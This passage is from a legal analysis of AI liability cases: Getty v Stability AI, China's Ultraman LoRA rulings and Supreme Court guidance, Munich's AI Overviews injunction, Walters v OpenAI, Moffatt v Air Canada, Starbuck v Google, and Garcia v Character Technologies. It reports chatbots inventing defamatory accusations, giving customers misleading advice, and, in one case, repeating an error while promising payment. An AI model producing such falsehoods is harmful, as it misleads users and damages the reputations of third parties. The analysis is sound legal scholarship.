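Some people used Stable Diffusion on Stability's computers, through DreamStudio or through a programming interface that other companies could build into their products. Others downloaded the code and weights and ran the model on their own machines.

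Stability can supervise a model it hosts. Its servers scanned prompts for celebrities' names and checked finished pictures for harmful content before returning them. Once someone downloads the weights, Stability no longer sees their prompts or pictures, and they can change the code or train the model further on other images. The company can still know what was in the original training data, but it can't stop a particular output. For example, blocking the prompts in Getty's abandoned copyright claim would not affect anyone already running the model on their own computer.

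The judge agreed that Stability had more control over the hosted versions. But she held that it also had enough control over the version 2 models that people downloaded, because it had trained them, chosen the data and written the code. This seems right for watermarks, because the tendency to draw them is in the weights that users download. The argument would be weaker if a user had retrained the model on new pictures and those pictures had caused the problem.

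Trade mark law considers how an average consumer would understand the mark, and the two groups of users were likely to understand it differently. The judge found that people who downloaded the model were technically skilled, and that many would recognise a watermark as a by-product of training. They were unlikely to think that Getty had made the picture, though they might think Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability. Many DreamStudio users knew less and might believe that the picture came from Getty. In trade mark law, then, a user's ignorance of the training data strengthens the case against the developer.

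It also mattered who had released the weights. CompVis, a university research group in Germany, had posted the first versions on its own pages. Stability had provided the computing power, announced the release and linked to those pages, but the judge held that it was not directly liable for the downloads. Under English law, funding, commissioning or procuring someone else's act is not enough for this kind of direct liability. Getty had chosen not to argue that Stability and the researchers were jointly liable, so the ruling does not show that a developer can always avoid responsibility by letting a partner publish its model.

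That left much of the use outside the case. Stability cited an article estimating that its official channels had produced less than 5.5% of all images made with Stable Diffusion and models based on it.

### Importing an infringing copy

In UK copyright law, "secondary infringement" covers people who deal in infringing copies, such as an importer of pirated DVDs. The term is not quite equivalent to "secondary liability" in the United States. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes its target as downstream dealings with infringing goods. The defendant must have imported, distributed or otherwise dealt with an "article" that is an infringing copy. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to believe, that it was one (Popple and Acton, 2026).

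The claim allowed Getty to allege infringement even though the training had happened abroad. An article made in another country can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, and that Stability imported the model whenever somebody in the UK downloaded it.

Both sides agreed that people who used DreamStudio or the programming interface did not download a model. Getty's theory of importation therefore did not apply to the hosted services, although hosting gave Stability more control under trade mark law. Stability was most exposed under copyright law for the weights it had given away. It was not responsible for the version 1 downloads, so Getty could pursue the copyright claim only over later versions.

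The claim failed because the judge decided that the weights were not an infringing copy. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Getty had not argued that they did, but said that the copying involved in making them was enough, and the judge disagreed.

Stability's knowledge could not change that result. The company admitted that at least some of Getty's images were in the training data, so it could hardly have claimed not to know about them. It could still have argued that it had no reason to think a set of weights was a copy of anything.

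The knowledge requirement could matter more to deployers if Getty wins its appeal. Suppose the bakery's design website were a British company that had downloaded Stable Diffusion and ran the model on its own servers. It would possess the model in the course of business, which can be secondary infringement if the model is an infringing copy. But it would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy, so not being able to see the training data might protect it at first. A detailed letter from Getty would make that defence much harder to sustain. The shop owner would face no such claim, because she never possesses the model.

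The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion had memorised the watermark. They explained that a model learns a watermark through training on many different photographs that carry it. If the watermark had appeared on only one photograph, repeated many times, the model would have memorised the whole picture. A model can therefore reproduce Getty's banner without having retained any of Getty's photographs, which is consistent with the finding that the weights stored no copies.

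The ruling is also limited because Getty conceded that the model held no copies. The judge therefore did not have to decide what would follow if somebody proved that the model had memorised a particular photograph. The Munich court had evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised the nine lyrics, and it found that the models contained copies. The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* allege that Stable Diffusion contains copies too.

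### The appeal

In December 2025 Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes her view that the appeal had "a real prospect of success" and concerned a point on which reasonable lawyers might differ. The Court of Appeal will have to decide whether an AI model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge thought the answer might have far-reaching effects on software generally. According to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, she refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark finding, so the company would have to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly.

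Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing in 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

A victory for Getty would make it risky for developers to offer weights for download in the UK if they had trained the model on unlicensed photographs, even if the training took place abroad. Developers could respond by keeping their models on foreign servers and selling access, which would also let them filter prompts and outputs. But users would then have even less chance of examining the model.

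The appeal cannot revive the claims that Getty dropped. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge had the court's order record that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright case and that she had not ruled on it. She therefore did not decide whether training a model in the UK on unlicensed photographs infringes copyright, or whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes the copy when a model reproduces a protected picture.

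## The Ultraman cases in China: when a user supplies the training images

In most of the American and European cases, the AI company had chosen the training data and its users could not see it. In a case in Hangzhou, however, users of an image platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television, and trained small models on them, so they knew which pictures had gone into those models. The company that ran the platform lost the case, although it had chosen none of the pictures.

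The claimant, Shanghai Xinchuanghua, enforces the Ultraman rights in China. A few months earlier, it had won a case in Guangzhou against a company that had not trained any model.

### A service that had trained nothing

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator. Another company provided the image generator (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). Users who typed "Ultraman" received pictures of Ultraman. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the website's operator directly liable, possibly the first such ruling by any court against a generative AI service. The plaintiff, Xinchuanghua, had asked for 300,000 yuan. It received 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, for infringement of its reproduction and adaptation rights, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*.

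The court awarded damages because the operator had not taken reasonable care. It had no channel for complaints, did not warn users that outputs might infringe somebody's rights, and did not clearly label its pictures as AI-generated. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* reports that the court required a warning because users are not clearly aware of the risk to copyright owners.

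These duties would have done little to prevent the copying. Anyone who types "Ultraman" already knows the character exists, and a label or a warning doesn't change the generated image. A complaint channel would at least have let Xinchuanghua report the problem before suing.

The court's other order had more effect. According to Mondaq, it required the operator to filter its service so that normal prompts about Ultraman would no longer produce pictures substantially similar to the character. Xinchuanghua also wanted the Ultraman pictures deleted from the training data, but the judges refused to order this because the operator had not trained the model. The operator was in a similar position to the bakery's design website.

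### Small models trained by users

The Hangzhou case concerned add-ons called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations). Training a LoRA on pictures of, for example, one character produces a small set of extra weights and leaves the large base model unchanged. When someone runs the base model with the LoRA, the extra weights make its outputs more likely to show that character.

Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran the platform. A user could upload pictures of Ultraman, choose a base model, adjust a few settings and train a LoRA. Once the user had published the LoRA, other people could combine it with the base model and enter their own prompts. The company argued that China's "safe harbour" for online platforms should protect it because it had only used third-party open-source models and had supplied no training pictures.

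The Hangzhou Internet Court agreed that the platform was not a direct infringer. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* explains that Xinchuanghua relied on its right to control the online distribution of its works. Users had uploaded the pictures and decided what to generate and publish, and nothing showed that the platform had provided the infringing works jointly with them. The platform could therefore be liable only for helping users infringe, and only if it was at fault with respect to the specific infringement.

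The court also held that the platform did not necessarily have to check users' training pictures in advance, but that it should have known about the Ultraman models and had done too little about them. In September 2024 the court ordered the platform to remove the infringing pictures and LoRAs and to pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of the claim.

Ma and colleagues see a consensus among Chinese courts that a platform does not infringe directly if its users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results. This is compatible with the Guangzhou ruling only because it concerns users who upload data. In the Guangzhou case, users supplied only a name, and the service provided everything else in the picture.

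### What the platform should have known

The Hangzhou judges started from the fact that the platform had adapted open-source models for paying customers, and expected it to know more than the original developers about how people used them. On that reasoning, a deployer has a heavier duty of care than a developer because it sees the uses and earns money from them. The platform sold memberships and points, and it rewarded users for publishing models. The court called this a direct economic benefit, although a membership costs the same whether or not the member draws Ultraman. American courts refused to treat Cox's flat fees as a direct benefit.

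Ultraman's fame was a major factor. Pictures of the character appeared on the platform's home page, under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", and in the LoRAs' cover images, so employees could notice the problem without inspecting any training data.

The add-ons also made the copying predictable. The judges accepted that an ordinary image generator's results are random and that a platform can do little about them, but a LoRA trained on Ultraman reliably produces Ultraman for anyone who uses it. The platform can also delete the LoRA file, whereas the company behind the bakery's fox has no particular file to delete.

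Finally, the court considered the platform's statement in its terms that it would not review what users uploaded. After Xinchuanghua sued, the platform blocked some of the material and began checking for infringement, which the judges took as proof that it could have acted earlier.

Xinchuanghua appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected that claim in December 2024 and left the copyright ruling in place. According to Hogan Lovells, the appeal judges saw the same late measures as a sign of a proactive attitude. The two rulings are compatible, since a company can be careless without setting out to gain an unfair advantage. But they leave a platform unsure how a court will judge a filter added after a complaint.

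Neither court treated the training as the main problem. CMS reports that the judges favoured a lenient standard for collecting data and training models, and a stricter one for generating and using the results. Mondaq notes that the first court also declined to order the removal of everything connected with Ultraman, because users might lawfully study or enjoy the character.

### When only the uploader knows

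The user who trained an Ultraman LoRA knew what it would draw. People who later used it probably knew too, because its cover image showed them.

The bakery's fox would be a harder case. Suppose a fan of the foreign series trains a LoRA on it, names the result "cosy fox" and publishes it on the design website, where the shop owner picks it from a list. Only the fan knows where the fox came from. The shop owner still doesn't, and neither does the website or the AI company that built the base model. Under the Hangzhou test, the website would probably not be at fault until the studio complained, since nobody there would recognise the character. The studio could sue the fan if it could find them.

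A Shanghai court did hold such a user liable in November 2025. A man named Li had trained a LoRA on pictures of Medusa, a character from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it for commercial purposes. He had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), but the platform owed nothing. According to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the platform was cleared because it had given users copyright notices, set up complaint and review procedures, promptly removed the infringing models, updated its screening and passed on the claimant's complaints. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported in May that the ruling had been upheld on appeal.

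The Shanghai judges also held that Li had contributed too little creativity to make the images protected works, so he had not infringed the right of adaptation, but he had still infringed the right of reproduction. A person can therefore count as the one who copied an image without being creative enough to count as its author. This weakens the shop owner's best argument about the picture on her screen, although her case differs from Li's because he picked all the training images himself and she picked none.

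Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) contrasts the Hangzhou platform, which lost because it had constructive knowledge, with the Shanghai platform, which won because nothing showed it was at fault. The Hangzhou court blamed its platform for missing what it should have noticed before anyone complained. Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Shanghai court, said in *AI侵权怎么判* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, that a platform owes no compensation if it promptly removes infringing material after a complaint, but the Hangzhou decision shows that this can't be the whole rule. Fame alone does not explain the different outcomes, because Medusa is a popular character too.

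The same standard can protect a company that trains its own model. A man asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the error and offered him 100,000 yuan if the address was wrong. He sued its developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong. Liang notes that neither side appealed.

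### Knowledge, control or profit

In these cases the duty of care depends mostly on control over outputs. The Guangzhou operator could block prompts for a model someone else had trained, and the Hangzhou platform could delete a LoRA whose training pictures it had not chosen. Knowledge determines when failing to use that control becomes a fault. In Hangzhou, the relevant knowledge came from looking at published pictures, which required no access to training data. After *Cox*, constructive knowledge of this sort would no longer make a platform contributorily liable in the United States.

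Profit is less useful for deciding responsibility than the Hangzhou judgment suggests. It can justify asking a company to spend more on prevention, but it seldom distinguishes one commercial platform from another, because nearly all of them charge fees or hope to.

Some Chinese scholars think that courts have put AI companies in the wrong legal category. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, the law professor Xiong Qi 熊琦 attributes this to official rules that don't distinguish between providing content and providing a service. Xiong would treat AI platforms as online service providers and apply the safe harbour to them by analogy. However, if a prompt consistently reproduces a protected work, the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters. A developer could do this, but the Guangzhou operator used another company's model and would have had to block prompts instead.

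Xiong also proposes that, after a valid complaint, platforms should label content that includes someone else's work. Such a label would have helped the second bakery to receive the fox. Wu Nan 呉楠 (2025), in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*, is closer to the Guangzhou court and defends holding the service provider responsible when it neglects its duty of care.

The awards were small. Xu Wei 徐伟 (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages for violating rights such as reputation should stay low because the provider's fault is usually negligence when a model generates something harmful, and each conversation reaches few people. The argument is weaker for a LoRA that thousands of people can download.

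### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. Liability is based on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026) in the court newspaper 人民法院报. In copyright disputes, a party's liability should match its control and duty of care, according to remarks by Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, reported in Meng 孟 (2026), *最高法发布重要《意见》*. Li said judges should consider the technology and business model, each party's part in generating the content, the steps it took, its profits, and who "fed" the model its training data.

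The last factor makes explicit the difference between the two Ultraman cases. More of the responsibility should move to the user if the user uploads the pictures, but it should stay with the developer if the developer collected them, as with the fox. The guidance does not rank the factors, so a court could still hold a platform liable for a LoRA that it promoted.

The rules on evidence may matter more. A copyright owner suing a developer or provider first has to show that the AI system generated content substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li's reason for requiring this of developers was that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. Under these rules, the studio would not have to prove that its fox was in the dataset.

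Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called this duty the guidance's biggest breakthrough (An 安, 2026, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*). But the duty arises only once somebody has sued, and a developer that scraped the web without keeping records may have nothing to hand over. That developer would then have trouble proving its defence, which gives other developers a reason to keep better records.

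Under the guidance, a developer that publishes free open-source code modules and explains their functions and safety risks may escape liability when somebody else uses them to infringe. An official commentary quoted by An 安 justifies this on the ground that the developer makes no profit and has no control over later users. But a complete set of trained weights may not count as a code module, so a company in Stability's position could not be sure of the exemption.

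The court left open whether training on works without permission is lawful, because the drafters disagreed. Li Zonghui, a law professor interviewed by Yi 伊 (2026) in *南京航空航天大学李宗辉：训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺*, considers the source of the training data important in deciding whether there is infringement at all, and advises developers to buy licences from collecting societies. Until the court decides whether such training is lawful, judges will have to weigh where the data came from without knowing whether the developer was allowed to use it.

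### What a user should have known

Under the guidance, users who knew or should have known of an earlier work infringe copyright if they use AI to produce something substantially similar, unless they have a defence such as fair use. The guidance does not expressly exempt other users from liability, but together with the fault rule it leaves the shop owner better off than she would be under American law, where her ignorance would only reduce the damages.

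The outcome then depends largely on how much checking judges expect. In March 2026 a Beijing court held a user liable for AI-generated videos that made false claims about a dead livestreaming host. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the court said users must verify AI-generated content before publishing it. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, urged people to check such material to protect others' copyright, reputation and privacy.

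Liu 刘 and Ma 马 argue for a duty of care on users in general, because they control the prompts, the settings and what they use the result for. The shop owner did control the decision to print a thousand bags. A court that took this view might expect her to run a reverse image search before printing. She should have known about the fox if the search found it, but if it found nothing, she would have done about as much as anyone can without access to the training data.

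## False answers: Google's AI Overviews, Walters v. OpenAI and Air Canada's chatbot

The shop owner could find out very little about her fox, but someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot can often check it against a public web page or a document they already have. Courts then have to decide whether the reader should have known the answer was false, or at least should have checked it.

The user's position also differs from that in a copyright dispute, where the user may become a defendant. A false accusation usually harms someone other than the user, who only reads it, while bad advice harms the user who follows it. In cases about false accusations, Google lost in Munich and OpenAI won in Georgia. Air Canada lost a small claim over bad advice in British Columbia.

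### Why the training data would not have warned anyone

A language model writes by predicting what is likely to follow the prompt and the text it has already produced. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that this works well for subjects that appear often in the training data, such as Richard Nixon's misconduct. For less familiar people, the model may fall back on statistical associations. ChatGPT 3.5 generated the false claim that Lemley had misappropriated trade secrets, possibly because he had written academic articles about trade secrets. Such inventions, usually called hallucinations, can include made-up quotations from real newspapers, because genuine reports of crimes contain quotations.

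If Lemley had been able to search all the training data, he would probably have found his own articles and no accusation. That would have suggested, but not proved, that the answer was invented, since a true accusation made after the data's cutoff date would also be missing. A developer can run the same search but has no reason to do so before somebody asks about Lemley. It can learn from testing how often its model invents things and about which subjects, but this doesn't tell it whether a particular answer is false.

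### Google's own words

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" brought up an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes and displays with the search results. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to anyone who typed the publisher's name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and unanswered letters among the signs of the supposed scam, and advised readers not to pay. A second search six days later produced similar accusations. The overviews also linked the publisher and its subsidiary to other companies. The publisher and its subsidiary denied any such connection under oath, and Google offered no evidence of one.

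In an interim judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) banned Google from repeating most of the accusations. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

Google argued that it was only running a search engine. A 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires search engine operators to act against a result only after they receive specific notice of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could check the whole web in advance and that the web would be hard to use without search engines.

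The Munich judges thought an overview was different because it reworded and reordered the results and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers. The judges therefore treated the text as Google's own statement. They added that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The same court had similarly relied on OpenAI's control of its models in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

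Google could also have checked the overview against the pages it was based on without contacting whoever wrote them. Under the rule for search results, the publishers would have had nobody to sue unless the falsehood was obvious, because the linked websites' owners had never made the accusations.

Google also had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer complaints on review sites were not enough. The judges refused to ban a milder claim, that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because the publishers had not shown it to be false. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human author's, because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they reflected nobody's convictions.

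The ruling does not clearly require Google to check every overview before displaying it. The judges considered whether a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but they did not have to decide because Google had received one. The publishers' lawyers wrote on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. By the time of the hearing Google was displaying a different overview, but it had not formally promised not to show the old one again.

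Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google announced an appeal. It also warns that chatbot companies might leave countries that follow the Munich court, since nobody can guarantee that AI answers are always correct. That seems too pessimistic in this case, because the injunction covers particular accusations against two companies, followed a complaint that Google had failed to investigate, and awards no damages. But a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation is a serious risk for a company that cannot fully predict what its system will write.

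### Readers who could have followed the links

Google's other main argument was that the links showed the information came from other websites, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users could check the sources and might know they needed to, but held that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it by further research.

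They compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper. German courts may hold a publisher liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside gives a different account, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made a complete statement by itself, and it contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

The judges also pointed out that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links. This is a good answer to Google, which offers the overview to save users that work. Techdirt cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study that found people click on links less often when an AI summary appears. Even a careful reader would have had to notice that the linked pages did not mention the publishers, which is harder than finding a sentence that contradicts the overview.

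### What the journalist knew

Frederick Riehl, the reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*, knew far more. He edited AmmoLand.com, a website about guns, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. In May 2023 he was researching a lawsuit in which the foundation accused Washington state's attorney general of harassing it. He already had a press release and a copy of the complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

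Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then entered a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first responded that it had no internet access and could not read documents. After he tried again, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money. Walters was actually a radio host and a spokesman for the foundation, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Within an hour and a half, Riehl knew the accusation was false.

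Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which requires a false and damaging statement of fact. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each enough to decide the case (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI's terms of use warned that outputs could be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". The conversation itself included two more specific warnings, the message about internet access and a message that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. Riehl could therefore see, without inspecting the training data, that it could not have contained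 the complaint.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, there would be no point in suing over hallucinations. But Judge Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl had the real complaint and never believed the accusation. A reader without the complaint or Riehl's experience might have believed it, despite agreeing to the same terms of use.

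### No evidence of negligence, and no harm

Judge Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Under Georgia defamation law, a publisher is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher in the same position would. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters called no expert to dispute this.

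Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", according to the ABA Journal. Judge Cason replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. That would be strict liability, but Georgia law requires negligence.

Walters might have done better with the narrower argument that a careful developer would have prevented ChatGPT from summarizing the document after correctly indicating that it could not read the link. An expert could have testified about this. Such evidence is expensive, and much of it is in developers' own records, but a claimant at this stage of a lawsuit can demand those records. Goldman also notes that judging OpenAI by industry standards is difficult because a company of its size largely sets those standards itself.

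As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes Judge Cason's finding that nobody at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received was false or probably false. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes made mistakes was not enough. A public figure will find this test almost impossible to meet for the first false answer, because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. A complaint could make the test easier to meet for later answers by alerting the company to the error.

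The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages. Goldman says the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance.

Tedone expects that a claimant would also struggle in England if the statement's only reader did not believe it, because the statement must cause or be likely to cause serious harm to reputation. Chatbots also give different users different answers, so it is hard to tell how many people received the same accusation. Often only the provider could find out, by checking its logs.

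### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

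In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, so it had to take reasonable care to ensure that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

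Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another or have to check one against the other. The contradiction between the chatbot and the website was enough for him, since Air Canada had no good explanation for it, and he did not ask for evidence of how other airlines tested their chatbots.

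That test is much easier for the claimant to meet than the one in *Walters*, but the difference is justified because Air Canada decides its own refund policy and can check the chatbot's answers against it. OpenAI had no copy of the foundation's complaint to check against, apart from the parts Riehl pasted in.

If another company developed the chatbot, it was not a party to the case. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it may have been a simple program with answers written by a person. The case is therefore evidence about the duties of deployers, but weak evidence about generative AI. It is also a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts. Still, a deployer that has licensed a language model would have trouble explaining why its customers should have less protection than customers who used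 an older program.

### What a disclaimer can do

Disclaimers helped OpenAI because American defamation law considers how a reasonable reader would understand the words. They counted whether or not Walters, who was not part of the conversation, had agreed to them. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses may therefore lose a defamation case because of warnings that only someone else saw.

A general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it does not help a reader decide which ones to check. A specific message that the chatbot cannot open a particular link gives the reader good reason to doubt its summary of that link. Riehl had both warnings, but many users of newer chatbots would have only the general one, because a chatbot that can search the web does not need to warn that it has no internet access. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will still carry as much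 weight when AI is more accurate and people rely on it more.

The Munich judges mentioned that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Google's explanations were behind a menu icon. A prominent warning might therefore have helped Google, but it would not have answered the judges' point that an overview is of little use if readers have to check everything in it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

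AEI supports the result in *Walters* because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify a chatbot's output. A newspaper that repeated a chatbot's false accusation would be easier to sue than the chatbot's developer, which makes sense for journalists because their job includes checking facts.

It works less well when the reader acts on the accusation privately. Suppose a flour supplier asks a chatbot about the bakery, reads that its owner once committed fraud, and refuses her credit. The supplier has published nothing, and she may never learn why he refused. If she does find out, the developer will cite its disclaimers. *Walters* would not necessarily defeat her claim, because she is a private person who suffered a real loss and the supplier took the answer as fact, but she would still have to prove negligence.

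### Design choices, fault and knowledge

Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that liability for AI speech would depend on a system's technical details. They compared a basic language model with systems that only quote existing text, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and systems trained further on human feedback. They also discussed Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide.

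These designs give a company different opportunities to catch an error. A basic model has no particular source for its answer, so its developer can measure and reduce the error rate but cannot check the answer against a document. A company that retrieves web pages can automatically check the answer against them. A system that only quotes may repeat someone else's falsehood, but it has less scope to invent one. A company can also have the model decline to answer when it lacks the necessary information, as ChatGPT did at first with Riehl's link.

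The Munich ruling fits this analysis well. Google was liable because its system composed new statements instead of only displaying links and extracts, and the judges expected Google to compare those statements with the sources. *Walters* supports the paper's warning that it would be hard to hold anyone liable in the United States, for many reasons. Two of the legal problems the paper identified, disclaimers and a company's state of mind, helped OpenAI win. But none of Judge Cason's three reasons was Section 230, so the case did not test the paper's claims about immunity.

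*Moffatt* suggests that technical details can matter less than Henderson and colleagues expected, because Rivers decided the case without knowing how the chatbot worked. But they were writing about American law and mainly about defamation and physical harm, not about a company's statements to its own customers.

They also opposed both broad immunity and broad liability, and wanted the law to reward investment in safer designs. The negligence test in *Walters* rewards such investment, at least for a company that can afford to document its efforts. The Munich injunction did not depend on fault, so Google's general investment in accuracy could not defeat it. Google might have avoided the injunction by checking the overview after the publishers complained.

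### Starbuck v. Google

A newer American case may give courts a better chance to examine how a developer built its model. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his claim on 24 July in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary rules at this stage and left the new questions for later. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta on similar grounds but dropped the case.

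Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. If he could prove that, he would have the kind of evidence about the developer's state of mind that Walters lacked. His source is the chatbot itself, which is poor evidence because a model that generates false accusations can also generate a false explanation for them. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Starbuck had no access to Google's training records when he asked the chatbot, but he can now try to obtain them through the lawsuit.

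## Garcia v. Character Technologies: product defects and the duty to warn

Since 2024, American families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in chatbots. They rely mainly on product liability law, under which a manufacturer can be strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful it was. Mark Walters, by contrast, lost his defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia partly because he could not show that the company had been careless.

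Megan Garcia's case was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented her. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Some characters come with the app, and users create others. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one. His parents noticed he had become withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

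Character Technologies ran the app and had trained the model behind it, so it was both developer and deployer. Garcia also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company. Google had supplied computing power, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

### Garbage in, garbage out

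A product has a design defect if the danger comes from how its maker planned it, so that every copy has the same fault. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), which describes a similar suit against OpenAI, a plaintiff can argue either that the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible.

Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleged that the training data was part of the defect. She cited the programmers' rule "garbage in, garbage out" and alleged that the company had used datasets widely known for toxic conversations, sexually explicit material and possibly child sexual abuse material. She argued that a model trained on such material will reproduce its patterns if it has no safeguards. She also alleged that the company used its users' conversations, including Sewell's, for further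 training.

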